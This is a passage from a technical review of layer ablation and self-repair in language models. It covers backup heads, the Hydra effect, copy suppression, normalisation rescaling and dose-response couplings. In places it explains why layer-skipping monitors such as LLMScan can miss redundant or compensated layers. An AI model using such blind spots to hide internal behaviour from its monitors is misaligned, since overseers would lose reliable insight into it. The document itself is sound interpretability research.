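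Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, mapped these limits in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, by removing every possible block of adjacent layers and, in a separate test, running each block twice. Accuracy collapsed in both tests when a block spanned layer 6. Removing a block past layer 25 did little harm, and running layers 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy. The output distributions at different layers also changed qualitatively at these two boundaries, so a model may have stages within which layers are partly interchangeable. The results cover one model and part of one benchmark, and the match between the accuracy changes and the output distributions is only a correlation.

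Westerhoff and colleagues searched six models for a "program" for each question that specifies which blocks to skip, keep or repeat. A program is valid if the model answers correctly when running it. Most questions had a valid program shorter than a full run through every block, though harder questions needed longer programs. The search may overstate how many layers are dispensable, since it can try many programs and counts any correct answer as a success. On multiple-choice questions, some programs appeared to succeed because of the right answer's position, not its content.

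The link between difficulty and program length may be consistent with the work on effective depth, even though Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found that models do not use more of their layers on harder problems. Those studies measured what a model does in a normal run, whereas the search finds which altered runs would succeed. A model might still answer an easy question correctly after losing more layers because the right answer starts with a larger lead over the alternatives.

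### Single-layer effects do not add up

Such a lead can hide how much a group of layers matters. Suppose "Rome" leads its only rival by 5 logits. Three layers each add 2 to the lead, and the rest of the model subtracts 1. No layer's contribution changes when another layer is removed.

| Layers missing | Lead of "Rome" | Probability of "Rome" | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.3% | 0 |
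| One | 3 | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Two | 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 |
| All three | −1 | 26.9% | 1.31 |

The loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Removing any one of the three layers barely changes the loss, but removing all three changes the answer and raises the loss by about ten times the sum of the individual increases. A monitor that removes one layer at a time and checks only whether the answer changes would detect no effect from any of them.

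A profile of logits would show these layers, since each removal lowers the lead by 2, but it would miss layers that duplicate each other. Suppose layers 10 and 12 both write the same fact to the stream, and layer 20 adds 3 to the logit of "Rome" if at least one copy is present. Skipping either layer 10 or layer 12 alone has an effect of 0, so the profile is flat at both, even though skipping them together has an effect of 3. Layer 20 isn't compensating in the single-skip runs, because its output doesn't change.

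In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the damage from removing layers departs from simple addition in real models. They divided four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters into groups of one or two layers and tested about 53,000 combinations of missing groups. Apart from a few critical groups, removing two nearby groups together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone. The extra damage shrank as the groups got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It remained when they replaced the missing layers with their average outputs, so the strange input that later layers receive when layers are skipped cannot be the whole explanation.

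The best combinations therefore spread out the missing layers. With four or more groups missing, removing the best single block of adjacent layers gave 18–588% higher perplexity than removing the best combination overall. When Su and colleagues fitted a simple linear replacement for each run of missing layers, the best choice became one block, or one block plus another run. This may help explain why pruning methods that repair the model can succeed with contiguous blocks.

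Goel and colleagues saw a similar contrast in LLaDA-8B. Their method skips the layers that change the stream's direction least, but never two adjacent layers. They compared it with skipping consecutive, evenly spread or random layers. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

| Layers skipped | Task | Similar but never adjacent | Consecutive | Evenly spread | Random |
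|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | GSM8K | 94% | 95% | 87% | 77% |
| 6 | HumanEval | 83% | 70% | 55% | 36% |
| 8 | GSM8K | 94% | 40% | 71% | 62% |
| 8 | HumanEval | 60% | 8% | 30% | 21% |

Skipping eight consecutive layers was disastrous, but on GSM8K, skipping six consecutive layers did no extra harm. Spacing isn't the only factor, since skipping evenly spread layers did much more harm than skipping the spaced layers the method selected.

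The joint effect of removing layers can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Su and colleagues found this for the critical groups, each of which more than doubled perplexity when removed alone. Once a model has failed, removing another critical group can't make it much worse. *Accordion* (2026), which studies a model that can run some of its layers twice, found joint effects of 0.15 to 0.33 times the sum for several sets of layers and close to the sum for another. Two layers that depend on each other could produce the smaller joint effects, because removing either one already makes the other useless.

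Single-layer effects can still give a usable ranking. Kim and colleagues found that choosing layers by their individual scores often worked nearly as well as complex searches over combinations. But in Su and colleagues' tests, removing four groups chosen this way gave 33% higher perplexity than removing the best combination in Qwen3-1.7B, and 581% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

A row of low numbers in a profile can therefore come from layers that do the same essential job, even if no later layer compensates. Zhao and colleagues' detector removes three adjacent layers at a time, which would still miss duplicates that are further apart.

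### Damage that disappears before the output

The profile records only the final output, so it also doesn't show what happens in the layers after the missing one. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) examined those layers in six models that make predictions from tables of data. They trained a separate decoder for every layer to read off a prediction at each depth. They then skipped one layer and measured how accurate the predictions were at each later layer.

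Skipping a middle or late layer often lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy then recovered, most clearly in TabPFN(v2). It generally did not recover when the first layer was skipped. Two models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, tolerated losing early layers better than the others, probably because they process the table more thoroughly before the first of these layers. Skipping a layer can therefore cause real damage that disappears before a monitor takes its measurement.

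Balef and colleagues call the recovery self-repair, but accuracy alone cannot establish that later layers changed their behaviour. Those layers may have added the same information as in a normal run, and that may have been enough to restore the right answer. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the later layers' own outputs with and without the ablation.

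## How do later components compensate for an ablated one?

The first known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in more than 99% of sentences.

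### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Three heads in the later layers, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, make the largest direct contributions to the right answer. At the last token, each attends to "Mary" and copies the name into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with average outputs from similar sentences about three unrelated people. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

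After the ablation, eight other heads that had contributed little to the answer contributed much more. Wang and colleagues named them backup name movers. Four of them behaved much like ordinary name movers. The rest varied, and two of those copied both names about equally. Two "negative" heads, which lower the logit of the right name in the intact model, also changed. One now lowered it less, and the other raised it.

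Ablating a backup head in the intact model has little effect, so the head seems unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this problem by ablating components together.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training produced the backups. They left open whether anything similar happens outside this one task.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues answered both questions with a much larger model that had no dropout in its training. This was a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and followed the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. (They centred the logits, which means subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary.)

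For each prompt, they first recorded how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to that logit. They then resample-ablated one layer, recorded all the contributions again, and averaged the results over the 15 replacement prompts.

One would expect an ablation to cost at least as much as the layer's direct effect, since it can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. For most prompts and layers it cost less. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in everything that came after the ablated layer:

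compensatory effect = Σ (ablated contribution − intact contribution), over all later attention layers and all later MLP layers

If the ablated part is an attention layer, the sum includes the MLP in the same layer, because it runs after the attention. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18. The attention in layer 20 then contributed substantially more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs that had been pushing the logit down now did so less. McGrath and colleagues called the increased contribution from later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

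They then plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect for all the prompts, one layer at a time, and fitted a straight line to each plot. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The variance explained measures how closely the compensation tracks the direct effect from prompt to prompt, not how large the compensation is. If later components always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would still explain 100% of the variance.

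Compensation was incomplete at every layer past 13, so ablating those layers still lowered the logit on average. After early ablations, later attention layers provided much of the compensation, but after an ablation at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the logit.

The experiment rules out dropout as a necessary cause of self-repair, although dropout might still strengthen it.

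### Measuring repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They define self-repair for the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Both changes are the ablated value minus the intact one. Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it changes the direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. When effects are counted as intact minus ablated, self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect, or 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

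The repair fraction divides self-repair by the direct effect:

repair fraction = self-repair / direct effect = 1 − (total effect / direct effect)

Here the repaired fraction is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. A fraction of 0% means no net repair, and 100% means full repair. If the direct effect is positive, a fraction above 100% means that the ablation raised the logit, and a negative fraction means that later components made the drop in the logit larger.

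This ratio is unstable when the direct effect is small, as it is for most heads on most tokens. The table shows two invented tokens.

| | Direct effect | Self-repair | Repair fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Token B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 500% |

The average of the two fractions is 275%, even though almost nothing happened at token B. Dividing the total repair by the total direct effect gives 1.05 / 2.01, or 52%, which is a fairer summary.

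Rushing and Nanda handled the problem by using only the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest. For some results, they also capped each token's repair fraction between 0 and 100%. Capping removes the absurd values but discards information, since a token where the damage doubled counts as 0% and one where the repair was three times the loss counts as 100%. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models cope with compression, instead divides average repair by average direct effect. Repair percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

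With these precautions, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair, usually partial, in many later-layer heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They traced some of it to changes in later heads and neurons, and some to the final normalisation.

### Another component takes over

In the indirect-object task, the takeover by backup heads seems to work like this:

1. In the intact model, the name movers copy "Mary" into the stream at the last token.
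2. The backup heads take their input from the same stream. When it contains the name movers' output, they attend less to "Mary".
3. If the name movers are missing, nothing turns the backup heads away from "Mary". They attend to the name and copy it themselves.

The evidence for step 2 comes from *Copy Suppression* (2023), in which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues analyzed the weights that connect the heads. They also tried to identify which part of the name movers' output the backup heads respond to. They tested the direction in the stream that raises the logit of "Mary", but most backup heads responded much as before after they removed it from the heads' input. The backup heads must be responding mainly to something else in the name movers' output, which nobody has yet identified.

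Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also copy names in some ordinary text, without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy the name. So both kinds of head can respond to the same cue, but the name movers normally act first and change it.

Some heads even respond this way to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into its input and ran the head again, its direct effect shrank, and it shrank more when they added a larger multiple. This is what one would expect if the output signaled that the head's task was already done. Other heads reinforced themselves instead, so the explanation cannot cover all of them. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that some basic heads have no backup, including induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

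### A cancellation stops

Anti-erasure needs no replacement for the missing component. It occurs when a later component has been cancelling part of the signal:

1. Component P adds 2.0 to a logit.
2. A later component N responds to P's output and subtracts 1.4. Together they add 0.6.
3. P is ablated, so N has nothing to cancel and subtracts 0.

Ablating P lowers the logit by 0.6, although P's direct effect was 2.0. By the definition above, the other 1.4 has been repaired. But no component is contributing anything new. Since N would cancel 1.4 of P's effect anyway, 0.6 is a reasonable estimate of P's net effect.

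McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how much this matters for interpretation. If N cancels P completely, ablating P has no effect because P's signal never reached the output. If P's signal does reach the output but a backup would fully replace it, ablating P also has no effect. A layer-importance profile would contain a zero in both cases, although P was responsible for the answer only in the second.

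The negative heads in GPT-2 small are a well-studied example of cancellation. In "All's fair in love and", early components predict a repeat of "love". A negative head in layer 10 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which can make "war" the top prediction. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In the indirect-object task, the negative heads suppress the correct name. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two main negative heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads.

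MLP layers also compensate for ablated components. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often did a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. Most of these top neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact run. The neurons most important for repair varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

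Whole layers can also cancel each other, which is closer to the situation of a monitor that skips layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbours averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean the vectors were unrelated.

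Patrawala and colleagues then removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, as happens when a layer is skipped. The next layer's output reversed to point partly in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in early layers. The next layer had thus gone from cancelling the missing output to supplying some of it. They caution that this is an unnatural state for the model and that the reversal may have a separate cause. They measured the direction of whole vectors, not the effect on any logit, so it is unclear how much of this would show up in a profile.

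### The final normalisation rescales everything

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so no head or neuron comes after these heads. When one is ablated, only the divisor in the final normalisation can change.

Let σ be the divisor in the intact run and σ′ the divisor after the ablation. Every contribution to the logit is divided by σ′ instead of σ, so

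ablated logit = (σ / σ′) × (intact logit + change in direct effect)

Subtracting the intact logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (σ / σ′ − 1) × intact logit + (σ / σ′) × change in direct effect

If the ablation shortens the vector in the stream, σ′ is smaller than σ and the ratio is above 1. The term with the intact logit is then positive whenever that logit is positive. Because the logit is usually much larger than one head's direct effect, a small increase in the ratio can offset much of the loss from removing the head. For example, suppose the logit is 12 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. With a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so the rescaling offsets almost half of the loss. With a ratio of 1.05, the change is 0.6 − 0.525 = +0.075, so the ablation raises the logit.

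The vector tends to get shorter because components' outputs often point in similar directions, and removing one that points the same way as the rest takes away some of the length. How much of that length is restored depends on what replaces the removed output. Rushing and Nanda tested three kinds of replacement on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. They counted how often the divisor shrank on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

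| Replacement for the head's output | Share of tokens where the divisor shrank |
|---|---|
| Output on another, random prompt | 90.66% |
| Average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

For another head in the same layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. The type of replacement does not always matter this much. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three types had similar effects on the divisor.

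Layer skipping is a form of zero ablation, so LLMScan and similar monitors use the replacement that shrank the divisor most often in this test. They also remove a whole layer rather than one head, so they could change the vector's length more. Rushing and Nanda's percentages don't show by how much.

Rescaling can restore the size of a logit, but it doesn't recover any information lost in the ablation. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can widen the gap between two tokens but can't change which has the higher logit. If the ablation has caused the wrong token to be ranked first, rescaling makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

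Estimates of how much rescaling matters vary widely. Rushing and Nanda calculated that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they used capped fractions and treat the figure as a rough indication. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trace self-repair to couplings already present in the intact model and attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to rescaling. The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. The main term in the formula is proportional to the quantity being measured, so rescaling should matter more for a token's full logit, which LLMScan uses, than for a modest gap between two plausible answers.

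Removing a model's normalisation layers eliminates their contribution to self-repair. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for every GPT-2 model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, with a small drop in accuracy. The logits of these models are exact sums of their components' contributions, so any remaining repair must come from later heads and MLPs.

### How much each mechanism contributes

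Gupta and colleagues split the repair in the indirect-object task into its sources. Their accounting has one term for each mechanism:

total effect = direct effect − reduced suppression − backup response − rescaling

Reduced suppression is anti-erasure by the copy-suppression heads. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, so it also includes any anti-erasure by neurons. Each term is positive if it favors the correct name.

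Ablating the ten most important name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL triggered changes later in the model that restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from the backup response, 0.32 from reduced suppression and 0.14 from rescaling. The suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so there was little more to gain once they stopped. With 20 or more heads ablated, the backup response contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression.

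They also compared six Pythia models of different sizes, removing a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits from each. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup and suppression heads at their last-token outputs from the intact model, so those heads could not react. The repair fractions below are calculated from their averages.

| Pythia model | Direct effect | Total effect | Repair fraction | Total effect with the reacting heads frozen |
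|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

In the 410M model, freezing a handful of heads removed nearly all of the repair. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the reaction of those particular heads was what protected the answer. (The 1.4B result is harder to read, since freezing the heads also reduced the direct effect slightly.)

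The three smallest models overcorrected on average, while the three largest restored less than half of the loss. One reason is that larger models had less suppression to release. Suppression amounted to about 25% of the logit difference in the 410M model and 5% in the 12B model.

The 32% for Pythia-6.9B is less than half of the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of about the same size. The two experiments differ in the task, the components ablated, what replaced the ablated outputs, and how the results were averaged, so neither figure can be used as a general correction factor for a 7-billion-parameter model.

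Ablating a whole layer can remove heads with opposing effects at once. In GPT-2 small, layer 10 (in Wang and colleagues' numbering) contains a name mover head, a negative head and four of the eight backup heads. Skipping it removes part of the signal, part of what cancels that signal and half of the known backups. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the head-by-head experiments suggest.

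### Repair varies from token to token

Repair varies a lot between tokens, so an average repair fraction is little help in reading the profile of a single prompt.

Rushing and Nanda plotted direct effects against changes in the logit for four heads in Pythia-410M, using 5,000 tokens for each. Two of the heads showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Some tokens showed almost no repair, while on others the repair was far larger than the original direct effect, so the model assigned the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. Another head had substantial direct effects, but these showed no clear relationship to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that one could assume the same rate of repair, such as 70%, for every late head.

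This seems to conflict with the tight fit that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23. Their prompts were all short factual statements, which may have made the compensation more uniform. Regular compensation can also leave irregular total effects, because the total effect is what remains after subtracting the compensation, and the subtraction removes most of the signal and leaves the noise.

Suppose that compensation averages 70% of the direct effect and that the direct effect explains 92% of the variance in compensation. If we ignore rescaling, the direct effect explains only about 68% of the variance in the total effect. If it explained 50% of the variance in compensation, that figure would fall to about 16%. A profile of total effects can therefore be a poor guide to direct effects even when compensation is fairly predictable.

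### When later components break down

An ablation can also have a total effect much larger than its direct effect. When removing a component with a positive direct effect makes later components perform worse, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and their measure of self-repair is negative. This happens because a layer can supply something that later layers depend on, even if it adds nothing to the final logit itself.

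A model's output can depend heavily on components with small direct effects. In the indirect-object task, the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John" because four heads in earlier layers mark "John" as the repeated name. These four heads write little that directly favours either name. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences that gave misleading signals about the repeated name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16 because the name movers now copied the wrong name. Replacing the outputs this way exaggerates the effect of skipping the heads.

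Chinchilla's early layers show the same pattern, with large effects that were almost entirely indirect. The gap between total and direct effect is likely to be wider for a monitor that skips a layer at every token of the prompt. That monitor's profile also includes the layer's effects at earlier tokens, which can reach the next-token logit only through the attention heads of later layers.

Breakage and repair can also occur together and offset each other. In the 2.8B Pythia model, the total effect was 0.48 and the direct effect was 0.89, which looks like moderate repair. With the backup and suppression heads frozen, the total effect rose to 1.77. Other components must have changed in that run in ways that hurt the correct name about as much as the ablation did directly. In the 12B model, the attention heads' net response was only 0.07 logits, but preventing the main backup heads from reacting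 increased the ablation's effect by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes in different heads may partly cancel, though they have not tested this. A total effect close to the direct effect therefore doesn't prove that later components were unaffected by the ablation.

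## Is compensation a reaction to damage or a coupling that was already there?

An ordinary ablation experiment cannot distinguish a reaction to damage from a coupling that was already there, because it measures later components only with the upstream signal present and with it gone. Suppose a later neuron contributes −0.8 to a logit in the intact model and 0 after the ablation. The same two readings would result whether its contribution shrank in proportion to the signal or stayed at −0.8 until the signal fell below a threshold and then changed abruptly. The difference matters because a coupling that was already there is part of the model's normal processing, while a reaction that occurs only after damage is little evidence of how the model handles an ordinary prompt.

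### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that models contain backup components that do nothing for a task until the main components fail. The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to fit this explanation. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads had no large negative effect in the intact model, so they had no suppression to stop when the name movers were removed.

Spare capacity might exist because layers perform iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the error left in the residual stream's estimate of the final output. If an earlier layer were missing, later layers would then have more error to correct. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) tested it on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network, whose blocks form four stages. In the first three stages, the blocks' estimation errors averaged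 close to zero, and their spread shrank from block to block, as expected if the blocks were refining a single estimate.

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) gives a mathematical version. If a block adds F(h) to the vector h, then to a first approximation

loss after the block ≈ loss before the block + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

where ∂L/∂h is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training favours blocks whose output points against the gradient, so each block acts roughly like one step of gradient descent. This predicts that later blocks will go on reducing the error after an ablation. It doesn't say whether they will do more than they would have done anyway, which is what separates self-repair from passive tolerance.

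Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is why backup heads stay quiet when the name movers have already copied the name. They also list evidence against the idea. Some tasks depend on specialised heads working in a fixed order, such as the heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and duplicating these heads may take too many resources. Balef and colleagues regard specialised circuits and iterative inference as compatible.

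Copy suppression can produce apparent self-repair without a spare component or any response to error. McDougall and colleagues studied one negative head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small on ordinary web text. In 80% of a sample drawn from the 5% of cases where the head had the largest effect, it was suppressing an earlier word that the model was about to repeat. When they deleted everything the head did except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head therefore regularly suppresses copying when the model is undamaged, and its apparent repair after an ablation is a side effect of having less to suppress.

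The suppressors also compensate for each other. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the layer-10 head, the unwanted prediction stayed in the residual stream, and a second negative head in layer 11 often suppressed it instead.

Ahmad and colleagues extend this reasoning to compensation in general. They propose that the later component already responds to the earlier one through fixed weights in the intact model, and that ablation only changes the input to that response. Testing this requires more than two readings, so they varied the upstream signal gradually.

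### From ablation to dose

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the verdict margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, about 480 to 600.

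Ahmad and colleagues gave one or two "core" MLP neurons in each model the activations those neurons had on the partner statement, which reduced the total effect on the verdict by 53–57%.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. The dose λ sets the neuron to

activation = m − (λ/2) × Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 it has the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the partner's activation. A lower dose therefore means a larger disturbance. Any replacement value v also has a place on this axis:

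λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later "directions" contributed to the verdict at each dose. A direction here is a unit smaller than a head or a layer, in most cases a single neuron. To measure its contribution, E, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in mirror image, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the direction supported the right verdict. The proposed law is a straight line:

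E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is the direction's coupling to the core. The direction is a counterweight, which opposes the core, if γ is negative, and a relay, which passes on the core's signal, if γ is positive.

A counterweight neuron can switch from lowering the margin to raising it while still opposing the core, because the core's effect reverses. In the intact model, the core pushes towards the right verdict, but once the dose is low enough, it pushes towards the wrong one. In Gemma, one neuron's contribution, summed over true and false statements, went from −2.1 to +3.9 over the full set of doses.

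Of the 81 directions, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had no clear slope and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

### A line fitted at three doses

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then ran the doses +½ and −½ to test it. For one counterweight neuron in Mistral, the fit on true statements was own = −0.404 and γ = −0.399. At a dose of +½ the line predicts

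E(½) = −0.404 − 0.399 × ½ = −0.60

| Dose | Role in the test | Contribution on the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Fitted | −0.80 |
| +½ | Held out | −0.60 |
| 0 | Fitted | −0.40 |
| −½ | Held out | −0.20 |
| −1 | Fitted | −0.01 |

At the held-out doses, the measurements differed from the predictions by at most 2.1% of the neuron's range. A neuron that switched on only after serious damage would have stayed near −0.80 in the first part of the table.

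Ahmad and colleagues chose this neuron from among the best fits, so it follows the law more closely than most. Across all the directions, the typical error was 9% of a direction's range. At the held-out doses, the lines explained 65% of the variation for Mistral, 80% for Gemma, 90% for Qwen and 91% for Llama (out-of-sample R²).

The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve could pass this test. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still. The experiment is good evidence that these directions respond gradually, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear.

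The models' weights, which ablation does not change, provide a second line of evidence. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how well the core's output aligned with the input weights of each later direction. Better-aligned directions tended to have stronger couplings, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The alignment cannot predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with a direction's effect in the intact model as with its coupling, so it does not test the coupling specifically. The main counterweights also appeared in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning.

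A simple form of iterative inference does not easily explain the counterweights. They oppose the right verdict in the intact model, and the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, so neither is correcting an error on these prompts. They could still reduce errors on average across the training text, as McDougall and colleagues found for the head in layer 10.

### The backup heads are a harder case

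Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had labelled the heads. They dosed two name movers by swapping in activations from a sentence with the two names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had by far the strongest coupling, −0.89.

Five of the seven were heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups, which suggests that those backups were not fully dormant. But their couplings were weak, between −0.02 and −0.13, and two other backup heads showed no measurable coupling. The swap may have missed the main trigger, which seems to be something in the name movers' output other than the name itself. Swapping the names would preserve whatever both versions of the sentence share, including any signal that a name has already been copied.

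Gupta and colleagues also found a difference between backup heads and copy-suppression heads. In Pythia models, they removed the name-copying heads' output from the input of selected later heads but left it in place for the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, much as they would after a full ablation. The backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less. A direct coupling to the ablated heads therefore cannot explain the backup heads' compensation, which must be a response to wider changes that follow a full ablation.

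The balance between the two mechanisms varies widely between models. In Pythia-410M, reduced suppression supplied 0.58 of the 0.86 logits of repair. In Pythia-1B it supplied none, and other attention heads more than made up for the loss. Copy suppression therefore cannot be the general explanation, even for this one task.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out true switching, in which a component has almost no coupling in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. Their main experiments cover one true/false task, read at a single answer token. They selected the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The law also applies only to doses from +1 to −1, the range between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and most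 responses level off beyond −1.

### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda put its contribution at around 30%, but as a share of a different quantity.

Rushing and Nanda's figure is a share of the ablated head's lost direct effect on the correct token's full logit. Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in a single later neuron's contribution could come from rescaling. If nothing else changed, rescaling would multiply that contribution by g, the old divisor over the new one, so

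change from rescaling = (g − 1) × intact contribution

The largest reported share of the change that rescaling could explain was 4.5%, for a Qwen neuron at a dose of −7, far outside the natural range. Its intact contribution was −2.86 and the rescaling factor g was 0.89, so rescaling could account for (0.89 − 1) × (−2.86) = +0.31 of the actual change of +6.94. At a dose of −1, the largest share was 0.6%. In half of the cases checked, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the direction opposite to the actual change. The Qwen neuron's contribution also went from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause.

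The interventions also differ. Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping in another signal may preserve the vector's length or even increase it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletion.

Gupta and colleagues zeroed or weakened heads in the six Pythia models, and their figures mostly fall between the two estimates. Normalisation offset 1–15% of the lost direct effect on the gap between two names. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is the closer guide for a monitor such as LLMScan, which deletes layers and records a full logit, although the estimate comes from single heads and random replacements.

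### The same wiring can receive different doses

Zero and mean ablation set a component to a fixed value, so the dose depends on the component's original value on that prompt. The table shows a hypothetical core neuron on two prompts. The later neuron is a counterweight with γ = −0.4, and its contribution changes by γ × (λ − 1).

| | Activation on the prompt | Activation on the partner | Dose when set to zero | Change in the counterweight's contribution |
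|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 0 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Prompt B | 1 | −3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The counterweight compensates four times as much on prompt A as on the other prompt only because the ablation removed more of the signal on prompt A. The wiring is the same for both.

Doses in real models vary widely. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but on individual pairs Ahmad and colleagues calculated doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. For one of the GPT-2 name movers, mean ablation fell outside the natural range on 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for the other. In resample ablation from a balanced set of similar prompts, the replacement is about equally likely to come from the same class, which changes little, or from the opposite class, which amounts to a full swap.

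This could explain some of the variation in repair that Rushing and Nanda observed between tokens. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses from recorded activations but inferred the responses from the fitted lines, which are unreliable for the most extreme doses.

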